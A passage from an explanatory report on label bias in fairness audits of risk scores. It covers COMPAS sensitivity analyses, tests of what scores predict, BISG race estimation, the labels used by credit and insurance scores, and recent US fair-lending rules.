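Fogliato and colleagues used the method to revisit the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Critics of the report replied that COMPAS was calibrated for rearrest. That defence depends heavily on the label. Calibration could fail if 4% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, depending on their scores, and it failed at 7% whatever their scores. In a separate test that compared the groups at each of the ten score levels, 20 hidden recidivists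 were enough to make calibration fail if they all had a score of 8. It took 30 when the researchers limited how heavily the hidden cases could concentrate at one level.

The researchers also tested another common defence, that the groups' error rates differ only because their reoffending rates differ. They set $\alpha$ to 0.12, which makes the reoffending rates equal. The gaps in error rates then exceeded the observed gaps for most ways of dividing the hidden recidivists between high and low ratings.

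Label error can also explain an apparent bias. A score trained on Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate White offenders' risk. It would pass the calibration test if 1,001 White reoffenders, 6.9% of the total, had escaped detection and had the scores needed to offset the overestimate.

Sensitivity analysis does not estimate $\alpha$, so an analyst needs other evidence to judge whether 4% or 7% is realistic. Fogliato and colleagues report that unequal policing does not seem to be a major factor in arrests for violent crime, though the evidence is limited. The evidence that it affects drug arrests is much stronger. Surveys suggest that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. A small $\alpha$ is therefore more plausible for a score that predicts any rearrest than for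 one that predicts violent rearrest.

The ranges can also be too wide to be useful. The AUC of COMPAS was about 0.69 for both groups. With $\alpha$ at 0.12, the true AUC for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 (barely better than chance) to 0.84.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents software that extends the approach to other kinds of error. The analyst draws a causal graph of how the data differ from what the organisation wants to know, then sets the size of the problem, such as the share of wrong labels. The software searches for the highest and lowest values the fairness measure could take. It needs only each person's group, label and prediction, so an auditor can use it without seeing the model or its inputs.

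The graph can include people missing from the data, wrong labels, and the organisation's other policies. For example, if a bank charges one group higher interest, that group's loans become harder to repay, and the resulting defaults appear in the data as a difference in risk. Fawkes and colleagues found at least one of these three problems in all 14 benchmark datasets they examined, and all three in about 60% of them.

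Measures that depend more on the label were more fragile. Demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction, was the most robust because it doesn't use the label. Predictive parity, which compares how often favourable predictions prove correct, was the least robust. In one test, the researchers trained a model on US census data to have equal error rates across groups. They allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the difference in error rates reached its largest possible value.

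Extra assumptions narrow these ranges, sometimes too much. If every reoffender in a group is assumed equally likely to be arrested, the range for the COMPAS false negative rate shrinks to a single number. That precision is probably false, because police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. Fawkes and colleagues advise running the analysis with few assumptions first, to see which ones affect the result most.

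### Does the score predict something it shouldn't?

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that requires neither the intended outcome nor an assumed amount of error. The analyst names at least one acceptable stand-in for the intended outcome, such as law school grades, and one forbidden outcome, such as race, then checks whether the score predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the forbidden one.

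1. Set aside some of the data. For each outcome separately, use it to fit a curve that turns the score into a probability of that outcome. This is called Platt scaling.
2. For everyone in the remaining data, calculate the loss on each outcome. Coston mainly uses log loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to what actually happened. A 90% prediction costs 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.
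3. If there is one acceptable outcome, subtract each person's loss on it from their loss on the forbidden outcome. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.
4. If there are several acceptable outcomes, rank all the losses within each person, from lowest to highest, and average the rank of the forbidden outcome. Compare this average with the averages that result from randomly shuffling each person's losses among the outcomes.
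5. If there are several tests, apply the Holm correction. The smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next no higher than 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. At the first failure, that test and all the remaining ones fail.

A low p-value means that the score predicts the acceptable outcomes better, which counts as a pass. A high p-value is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

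Coston first tried the test on a model that uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, with a p-value of about 0, but not for race, coded as White or non-White, where the p-value was about 1. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of applicants. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades.

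For COMPAS, the acceptable outcome was rearrest within two years, though Coston stresses that this outcome is questionable. The test for being under 25 gave a p-value of about 1. The test for race gave 0.0255, just above the Holm threshold of 0.025, so COMPAS passed neither. With only one test, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed for race. However, an appendix lists the race comparison as a pass, with a p-value of about 0.

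### How much of the result comes from base rates?

In the law school data, 93% of applicants are White, so predicting a 93% chance of being White for every applicant gives an average log loss of only 0.25. Half the class has first-year grades above the median, so predicting a 50% chance of above-median grades for everyone gives 0.69. Race therefore has a lower log loss than grades even when a model has no information about either.

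The ranks have the same problem. Guessing a 93% chance that each applicant is White gives every White applicant a loss of 0.07 on race, while every applicant's loss on first-year grades is 0.69. Race would therefore have a lower loss than first-year grades for 93% of applicants and a higher loss for the other 7%. In Coston's results, race ranked best for 91% and worst for 5%.

The table compares the average gaps in log loss that Coston reports with those from constant guesses. A positive gap means the forbidden outcome had the lower loss. Except for race and first-year grades in the law school data, the constant-guess gaps are approximate because they use base rates inferred from other figures.

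| Outcomes compared | Gap from constant guesses | Gap Coston reports |
|---|---|---|
| Law school: race and first-year grades | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Law school: gender and first-year grades | about 0 | −0.03 |
| COMPAS: under 25 and rearrest | just under 0.2 | 0.14 |
| COMPAS: race and rearrest | about 0 | −0.03 |

Base rates account for most of the race gap in the law school data. On squared error, which Coston also reports, they account for nearly all of it (0.18 of 0.19). The age gap is smaller than constant guesses would produce, so the information in the COMPAS score moved the comparison towards rearrest. The tests for gender in the law school data and race in COMPAS are more informative, because the outcomes in each pair have similar base rates.

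Platt scaling only partly prevents base rates from distorting the comparison, though Coston argues that it does so by putting the outcomes on a common scale. It corrects a score whose predictions centre on 50% when the outcome occurs 93% of the time. But it can't make a lopsided outcome as hard to guess as an even one, and a constant guess of 93% is already perfectly calibrated. Without scaling, the law school model passed the race test.

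The appendices contain no comparison with a constant guess, but one of their results strongly supports the objection. Coston also ran the test with high family income as the forbidden outcome. About 8% of applicants had high family incomes, and the model could barely identify them, with an AUC of 0.54. It still did not pass, because its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92% of applicants, which is also the share who did not have high incomes.

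A model trained specifically to hide race provides further evidence. This training cut the AUC for predicting race from 0.89 to 0.64, about the same as the AUC for predicting who passes the bar (0.65). The p-value stayed at about 1.

The law school model contains a lot of information about race. An AUC of 0.89 shows this, because AUC does not depend on the base rate. A better test could divide each loss by the loss from a constant guess. Race would probably still do better than grades on that measure, but family income probably would not.

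Even an improved test would not detect most proxy-target bias. The hospital score predicted spending well but barely predicted race, so it should pass a test that treats spending as the acceptable outcome and race as the forbidden one. An analyst could instead treat illness as the acceptable outcome and spending as the forbidden one, but only if they already suspected the label and had records of illness. Those records would also be enough to draw the diagnostic chart.

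### Data bias profiles

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but does not specify how. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) suggest a "data bias profile" of three numbers, which a developer could calculate without outside data and publish with a dataset. Two of these are the difference between the groups' shares of the data and how well the other inputs predict the protected characteristic, measured as an AUC.

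The number for label bias is the separation difference. The developer trains a model on the recorded labels and measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones. For an advantaged group $a$ and a disadvantaged group $d$,

$$SD = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{AUC}_{a,d} - \text{AUC}_{d,a}) + (\text{AUC}_{a,a} - \text{AUC}_{d,d})\big],$$

where $\text{AUC}_{a,d}$ is the probability that a positive case from group $a$ scores higher than a negative case from group $d$. If some positive cases in the disadvantaged group carry negative labels by mistake, the model should find that group harder to separate, and the number should rise.

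Ceccon and colleagues damaged the training data in seven datasets and tested the models on undamaged data to see which data problems matter most. In a set of chest X-rays, the model found positive cases in men and women at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.01. Removing every woman from the training data raised the gap to 0.06. Keeping the women but changing 20% of their positive labels to negative raised it to 0.09, and changing all of those labels raised it to 0.48. Across the datasets, wrong labels generally did more harm than leaving people out, especially when other inputs revealed group membership.

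The separation difference rose with the number of changed labels in nearly all the datasets, but hardly moved on COMPAS. The researchers give no threshold for a worrying value. They also warn that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. The separation difference could also rise without any label error if the outcome is harder to predict in one group.

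A more serious weakness is that the experiments changed labels at random, which makes the labels harder to predict. In the two-group hospital example, the label is wrong in a perfectly predictable way. The model predicts spending exactly, so every AUC in the formula is 1 and the separation difference is zero. A low separation difference is therefore no evidence that the label matches the intended outcome.

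### When group membership is also an estimate

Comparisons between groups require knowing who belongs to each one. US law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for credit other than mortgages, so lenders and regulators often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines census data on surnames and places. For each racial group $k$, let $a_k$ be the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that group, and let $b_k$ be the share of the group's national population that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant belongs to group $k$ is then

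$$\frac{a_k b_k}{\sum_j a_j b_j}.$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a neighbourhood contains 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its White population. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black.

The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race, which is untrue if relatives live near each other. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). On Florida voter records, BISG had an error rate of 15.1%, and it often misclassified minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White (*STRATA*, 2025). *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) describes a method that reduced the average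 error in Florida from 10% to 4%.

These errors can make the gap on a diagnostic chart look smaller or larger than it is. In the hospital example, people with a score of $6,000 have an average need of 6 in group A and 8 in group B. If 15% of the people assigned to each group belong to the other, the averages become 6.3 and 7.7, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4. But if the method mostly misses people in group B who live in affluent areas and can easily get to a doctor, the people still assigned to group B are those with the worst access to care, which could make the gap look larger.

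The measured gap also depends on how the analyst uses the probabilities. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants, a gap of 20 points. Half the applicants have an accurate 80% probability of being Black, and the other half have an accurate 20% probability. If approval depends on surname and address only through race, the lender approves 64% of the first half and 76% of the second, a gap of 12 points.

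- Assigning everyone to their likelier group gives a gap of 12 points. Meta used this kind of rule, with a 50% threshold, to measure racial differences in who sees its adverts, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025).
- Counting each applicant as partly Black and partly White, in proportion to the probabilities, gives a gap of only 7.2 points.
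- Regressing approval on the probabilities gives the correct answer. Approval falls by 12 points as the probability rises by 0.6, which is 20 points for a rise from 0 to 1.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, explain when each method works. The proportional method is right only if race is unrelated to approval among people with the same surname and address, which is rarely plausible. The regression works only if approval is unrelated to surname and address among people of the same race. A lender that treats poor neighbourhoods differently breaks that condition, so Fisher and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames alone, which gives less precise results. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, their approach cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval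 rates from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. All three are affiliated with Stratyfy, a lending-software company.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied regressions that use a single estimated race for each person. Insurance regulators are increasingly considering such estimates, including in Colorado's draft tests. Using North Carolina voter records and car insurance premiums, they found that estimated race could make disparities look either smaller or larger than self-reported race did. Misclassification mixes the groups, which usually narrows the measured gap. But it can also widen the gap, because the errors vary with an area's racial make-up and wealth, as premiums do.

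Comparisons in lending also differ on whether estimating race overstates or understates disparities. Mortgage lenders have to record race, which lets researchers check BISG against applicants' own answers. Xin and colleagues cite two such studies in which BISG overstated disparities. For small-business loans on an online marketplace, Fisher and colleagues report an approval gap of 1.4 points with the proportional method, compared with 2.3 points when researchers estimated race from images. No standard correction would fix both errors, so a lender needs to know the race of some applicants to find out whether its own estimate of the disparity is too high or too low.

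## What do credit scores predict?

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. The two best-known brands in the United States, FICO and VantageScore, base their scores on credit reports, the records of borrowing and repayment that three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep on most adults. Lenders use the scores to approve loans and set interest rates, and insurers use credit data in setting premiums.

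FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, written for consumers, says a score predicts how likely a person is to pay back a credit obligation "as agreed". The recorded label is narrower. Equifax, which sells a FICO score, says it measures how likely someone is to fall more than 90 days behind on payments within two years. John Ulzheimer's VantageScore article *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017) gives almost the same definition for all scores built on bureau data: going 90 or more days past due on any obligation within 24 months. The industry calls this the "performance definition".

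FICO takes two snapshots of each person's credit file, 24 months apart, according to its *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*. The first supplies the inputs, and the second supplies the label by showing whether the person was a good or a bad payer in between. According to VantageScore's *Credit Score Stability in a Changing Risk Environment* (2009), the first VantageScore counted people as "bad" if any debt became 90 days late and as "good" if they were never more than 30 days late. People whose worst lateness fell between those limits were counted as neither.

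The definition can also change with the score's version or purpose. VantageScore's industry timeline (2020) lists a new "proportional performance definition" among the changes in FICO 08. In 2012, FICO proposed a mortgage rule to US bank regulators under which only a mortgage 90 days late would count. The proposal is attached to a memo for the public file, *Meeting with Fair Isaac Corporation to Discuss the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Sloan, 2012).

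### Creditworthiness and profit

Creditworthiness usually means the ability and willingness to repay. The label matches this only roughly. It classifies someone who never misses a mortgage payment but leaves a disputed card balance unpaid for three months as a bad payer, yet it excludes people who are 60 days late on everything for two years or who first default in month 25. Ulzheimer also rejects the common belief that scores are meant to predict whether a person can afford a loan.

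The label also differs from the lender's profit. For example, suppose a default costs the lender 60% of a one-year, $10,000 loan. A borrower with a 5% chance of default who pays 8% interest brings an expected profit, before the lender's own costs, of 0.95 × $800 − 0.05 × $6,000 = $460. A borrower with a 10% chance of default who pays 20% brings 0.90 × $2,000 − 0.10 × $6,000 = $1,200. A lender that sets its cut-offs and prices for profit may therefore prefer the borrower with the worse score. VantageScore tells lenders to judge a score within their overall profit and loss, and warns that its published default rates are not the probability of default for any particular lender.

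### Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders can observe repayment only on loans that were made. This problem, called selective labels, can affect most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on risk estimates under selective labels, reports that the online lender LendingClub rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications from 2012, or 86%. LendingClub made no loans to the 180,903 applicants with scores below 660, so its data contain no evidence on how they would have repaid.

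A general credit score is less affected by this problem, because a person whom one lender rejects for a mortgage may still have a car loan on file. But some people have no repayment to observe. FICO looked at consumers whose files contained a debt in collection or an adverse public record but no earlier credit account. Only 18.8% of them had enough repayment history over the next 24 months to be labelled good or bad. FICO argues that lenders had probably picked that 18.8% carefully, so a score built on them would be too generous to the other 81.2%. The statistical point is sound, although FICO has a commercial interest in making it, since its competitor VantageScore advertises that it scores millions of people whom other models leave out.

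Lenders try to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called *reject inference*. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to assign outcomes to the rejected ones, and retrains it on both groups. This works if approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded information would have repaid equally well.

Suppose 200 applicants look identical on paper. A loan officer approves 100 of them, and five default. Reject inference assigns five defaults to the other 100 as well. If the officer rejected those applicants because of real warning signs that never reached the file, 20 of them might have defaulted. If he rejected them out of prejudice, the number might be two. The lender's data are the same in both cases, so the lender can't tell from them whether the model is too lenient or repeats the officer's prejudice.

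In 2004, Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to the literature review in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026). More elaborate statistics may not help. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. Its author had worked on an earlier analysis that used these data to correct for the missing outcomes, and now concludes that the data do not identify what the correction is meant to correct for. The same paper cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who studied lenders that retrain their models repeatedly and found that reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of true cases it catches, collapses.

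Missing repayment data also limits fairness tests. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can compare approval rates without knowing who repaid, but any measure that uses repayment covers only the people the lender accepted. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, that group's accepted borrowers will tend to be unusually reliable. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a published model can change the population it scores, so that each round of lending produces data from different people.

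Missing applicants even distort comparisons between scores. Milliman's *FICO Score 10 and FICO Score 10 T model assessment* (2023), which FICO commissioned, compared two newer scores with an older one on 1.85 million mortgages. Lenders had used the older score to approve those mortgages, so the data excluded most people who scored low on it. This makes the older score look less informative than it is. Milliman warns that its results may therefore overstate the newer scores' improvement, and calls the problem "pervasive" in the credit industry. FICO complains that the same effect makes VantageScore look better in comparisons with the older FICO scores.

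### The loan and the creditor affect the outcome

Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on the terms of the loan. On a five-year loan of $15,000, the monthly payment is about $304 at 8% interest and $432 at 24%. If two borrowers can each spare $400 a month, only the one with the 8% loan can make the payments. If lenders charge one group more, that group's default rate will overstate how unreliable its members are.

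The mortgage crisis is a large-scale example of this. VantageScore reports that consumers with a score of 750 (on a scale that then ran from 501 to 990) defaulted at a rate of 0.4% in 2003–2005 and 2.4% in 2006–2008. It attributes the change mainly to exotic mortgages, unverified incomes and inflated appraisals. When VantageScore excluded property loans, the relationship between score and default barely changed. The economy was also getting worse, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the loans from the effects of falling house prices and job losses.

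A missed payment also counts only if it reaches the credit file. During the pandemic, Congress let affected borrowers ask to pause mortgage payments for up to a year, and Milliman restricted most of its analysis to an earlier cohort because of such measures. According to VantageScore's *Lender FAQs*, some "buy now, pay later" companies do not report to the bureaus, and in May 2023 the bureaus deleted medical collections of under $500. Two people with the same unpaid bill can therefore have different labels because of who they owe, or when. Labels would also differ if some creditors pursue late payers more patiently than others. These practices bias the label against a group only if its members deal with the stricter creditors more often.

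### Noisy scores are a separate problem

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) is the best-known study of unequal precision in credit scores. Unequal precision is a different problem from a biased label, though readers sometimes cite the study as evidence of one. Blattner and Nelson linked TransUnion credit reports for 50 million people to property records, data on mortgage lenders and a marketing dataset with social characteristics, then tested how well VantageScore 3.0 at the time of a mortgage application predicted later default. For rejected applicants, they used defaults on other debts, such as car loans, which track mortgage default closely among people who do get mortgages.

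The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants, and its $R^2$, the share of variation a model explains, was 16% to 18% lower. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the disadvantaged group more weight, hardly helped. About half the gap came from what was in the credit files, such as few loans, a short history, past defaults or only one type of loan. Blattner and Nelson attribute the rest to differences in how defaults are reported and how predictable they are.

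To estimate what this costs borrowers, they modeled a lender that sees a noisy score and some other signals. They used a natural experiment to learn how often applicants near the approval line default. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators examine whether banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected these extra borrowers, so the difference between their default rate and the average indicates how much the bank learns from its screening.

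In the model, the estimated standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise for both groups would cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it was inefficient to reject.

Noise has this effect even if it averages out to zero. A lender who knows that a score is noisy gives it less weight and assumes that the applicant is closer to average. If quality has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise has variance $\tau_g^2$ in group $g$, the lender's best estimate after seeing score $s$ is

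$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau_g^2}\,(s-\mu).$$

Let quality have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and suppose the lender approves anyone whose estimate is at least 0.5. With perfect information it would approve 31% of each group. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B, it approves 29% of A and 23% of B. Strong applicants in group B cannot show that they are strong. (With a cut-off of −0.5, noise would help group B instead, because it would also hide weak applicants.)

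Blattner and Nelson treat default as the true outcome and measure how far credit scores scatter around it. They note that the problems they study don't necessarily shift a group's average prediction. Completing every credit file would not remove a bias in the default label itself, and the added data might let a model reproduce that bias more precisely.

### Would another definition of default change the gaps?

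A shorter window or a lower threshold could change who counts as a defaulter, and so how large the differences between groups appear. Direct evidence on this is scarce. VantageScore's online tool, RiskRatio, plots the risk of becoming 30, 60, 90 or 120 days late over 6, 12 or 24 months, but by score band and type of credit, not by demographic group. Recent fairness studies tend to use one definition of default without testing others. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, analysed 20,000 applications to a lender in southern Europe, using default within twelve months. A simple model had an AUC of 0.734, and its favourable-decision rate for the disadvantaged group was 67% of the rate for others. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 and lowered that ratio to 58%. The study cannot show whether better prediction would also have widened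 the gap with a 24-month definition.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) makes a more extreme substitution. Its African data record whether people have a bank account, not whether they repay loans. The paper defends the data because they cover gender, education and rural residence unusually well, and argues that its method works for any label. But it also warns that the size of the gaps between groups does not apply to loan default. A rural respondent may have no account because of how banks supply services, which has little to do with whether she would repay a loan.

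The types of debt that a label counts may matter more than the time window it covers. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36% of Black 30-year-olds had recent late payments on non-medical collections, mostly phone, television, electricity and gas bills. The figure was 24% for medical bills, 15% for credit cards, 14% for student loans and 10% for car loans. Almost nobody was behind on a mortgage. A label restricted to loans and cards would leave out the two most common categories. VantageScore stopped using medical collections as an input in January 2023 and reports minimal effects on predictive performance, but removing an input does not change the event that a model learned to predict.

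### The case for default as the label

Spending was a poor guide to illness because people could be very ill and still have little spent on their care. Default is much closer to what a lender needs to know. It is an observed event that costs lenders money and can harm the borrower. The best recent evidence suggests that scores predict fewer defaults among disadvantaged borrowers than actually occur. Predicting more defaults than occur would be a clear sign of unfairness to those borrowers.

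Bakker and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax data, including self-reported race, for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore 4.0 of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people and 39% of Asian people. At the same score, the figure was 54% for people whose parents' incomes were in the bottom fifth and 43% for those whose parents' incomes were in the top fifth. The score underestimated the risk for the disadvantaged groups. Adding the information that race carries would widen the gap between average Black and White scores from 100 points to about 130.

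This contradicts VantageScore, which reports that people with similar scores have similar default rates and that its tests show no statistical bias. Bakker and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to VantageScore's use of ZIP codes to estimate race. When they did the same, the difference largely disappeared. Their test covers four years while the label covers two, but a 2007 Federal Reserve study they cite found the same pattern over 18 months. The evidence on mortgage applicants is mixed. Two earlier studies they cite found more mortgage delinquency among Black borrowers than among White borrowers with similar scores, but a later version of Blattner and Nelson's paper found no such difference.

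Bakker and colleagues also compared people with the same later repayment record, and the gaps in their earlier scores remained. A Black borrower who goes on to pay everything on time is therefore likely to have started with a lower score than a White borrower who does the same. This result and the previous one seem to conflict, but both can be true because an imperfect model pulls reliable people's scores towards the average for others with similar files.

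At a score of 650, recorded delinquency is 14 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers. Suppose the score is meant to predict whether a person would have fallen behind if all creditors had offered the same terms and reported missed payments in the same way. Label error would then overturn the calibration result, and the score would be too harsh on Black borrowers at 650, only if the label overstated their delinquency by over 14 points more than it does for White borrowers.

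Unequal loan terms probably cannot account for all of that, since phone and utility companies offer fairly standard contracts. Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth together account for at most 10% to 35% of the repayment gaps by race, class and hometown. The Black–White gap was 37 points both in the whole sample and among the 4,100 people whose income exceeded $300,000 in every year from 2004 to 2008. The researchers also compared children who moved at different ages, and they attribute at least half of the differences between hometowns to where people grew up. They conclude that delinquencies, not the scoring algorithm, are the underlying cause of unequal scores.

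Ability to pay includes more than income and wealth. In a survey of 702 people aged 22 to 30, Black respondents were 11 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment in the past year, after controlling for education and the county where they grew up. The difference shrank to about 2 points once the researchers accounted for money given to others, money the respondent could borrow, and how often others had asked for help. The survey is small, and the researchers doubt that such transfers explain most of the national gap.

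The evidence makes it hard to argue that credit scores exaggerate Black borrowers' risk of the recorded event. It is less decisive on whether that event is the right one to predict. Mortgage delinquency is relevant to mortgage lending, but it depends on the terms of the mortgage, which may be unequal. Phone bills largely avoid that problem, but an unpaid phone bill at 24 may be weak evidence about whether someone will repay a mortgage at 35.

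### What the law requires lenders to explain

A lender that refuses credit in the United States must send the applicant an *adverse action notice* with the main reasons or instructions for obtaining them. The reasons usually come from the score's inputs. Equifax supplies four reason statements with its FICO score, or five where regulations require it, and VantageScore publishes a full list of its reason codes. An applicant might learn that her balances are too high for her credit limits. The lender does not have to tell her in the notice that the score predicts a 90-day delinquency on any debt, or explain why it considers that the right thing to predict, so the reasons can be accurate even if the score has the wrong target.

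Until this year, the effects test in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, offered a more direct way to challenge a label. The test allowed a practice with a disparate impact only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less disparity. Predicting default is plainly a business need, but a borrower could in principle have argued that another definition of default would serve the lender as well and exclude fewer people.

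The CFPB's April 2026 rule removed the test, so that route is no longer available under the regulation. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports the agency's reasoning that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit tests based on effects. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted such tests. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, neutral criteria are still unlawful if a lender designed or applied them as proxies to intentionally favour or harm a protected group. This exception would cover a lender that chose postcode as a substitute for race, but it would rarely cover one that adopted the industry's standard label because other lenders use it. The rule leaves the requirements for adverse action notices unchanged.

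The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the rule in federal district court in Washington, DC, in May 2026. It asked the court to vacate the rule, arguing that the rule is contrary to the Act and that the process behind it was defective, but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. NCLC points out that borrowers can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act in their own cases.

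Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act over mortgages and other loans secured on a home. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, and a January 2026 proposal to repeal the housing department's disparate-impact regulation would not change the statute. Borrowers have to rely on state law for claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, but not all of these statutes clearly cover unintentional effects.

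## What do insurance scores predict, and when does the price follow something else?

A *credit-based insurance score* uses much the same files as a credit score, but its developers train it to predict insurance losses instead of missed payments. Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, released the first modern version for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. FICO estimates that about 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers use these scores in states that allow them, according to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a summary by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

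Developers build an insurance score much as they build a credit score, by matching old credit files to what happened afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress on car insurance, describes several possible labels. Some models predict whether a customer will file a claim. Others predict the total the insurer will pay on claims, after adjusting for factors such as age and driving record. The most common label was the *loss ratio*, which is claims paid divided by premiums received.

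Insurers call the scores valid because they predict claims. They argue that if customers with low scores cost more to insure, ignoring the scores makes lower-risk customers subsidise them. This argument doesn't depend on knowing why credit predicts claims, and nobody knows that with confidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered several explanations, including general caution, the stress of money troubles, miles driven and poorly maintained cars, but did not have enough evidence to choose between them.

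### The 2007 study of car insurance

The FTC obtained records of policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001 from five insurers that together had 27% of the market, and added data on race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid nearly twice as much on the tenth of customers with the lowest scores as on the tenth with the highest. After the FTC controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was 1.7. Low-scoring customers had more claims, but their average claim was about the same size as that of high-scoring customers, except under comprehensive cover, which includes theft.

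The scores were much better at ranking groups than at picking out individuals. The lowest-scoring tenth had only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars.

Using scores raised the average predicted claims cost by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic Whites and 4.9% for Asians. The FTC then tested whether the scores were only a proxy for race. When it added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model, the increases fell only to 8.9% and 3.5%. It attributed the difference, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, to the score acting as a proxy. Scores also predicted claims within each group. The FTC tried but failed to build a score that predicted claims as well with smaller gaps between groups, even when it trained one only on non-Hispanic White customers.

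Consumer groups rejected the study, objecting that if insurers never had to explain the connection, they could price by hair colour (Consumer Federation of America, 2007). The comparison is a little unfair, because hair colour would have to predict claims first. But the objection does identify a gap in the study. Controlling for race can show that a score is not just a feature proxy, but not whether claims measure risk equally well for everyone, because every test in the study uses claims as the correct answer.

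### Newer evidence from home insurance

*Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of home insurance, linked 70 million policies to mortgage records and to estimates of each property's disaster risk. In 2024, homeowners in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid about $550 a year more (24% of the average premium) than those in the highest fifth for similar cover. Controlling for disaster risk did not shrink the gap.

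Credit scores correlate with other things that affect premiums, such as past claims and how much people shop around, so part of this gap might come from those things rather than the score. A brief ban on insurers' use of credit information in Washington State helps separate these effects. The state's insurance commissioner imposed the ban in June 2021, and a court overturned it that October. After the ban took effect, homeowners with low credit scores paid about $175 a year less and those with high scores paid about $100 more. This removed about 70% of the gap, which returned soon after the ban ended.

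The policy data contain no claims, so it is harder to tell whether the extra $550 matches extra claims. Blonz and colleagues found higher claim rates, and higher losses relative to coverage, in ZIP codes with lower average credit scores. Their control for disaster risk does not include kitchen fires, burst pipes or theft. They estimate that natural hazards account for only 10% to 35% of premiums in a given year, so credit scores could be predicting some of the losses behind the rest.

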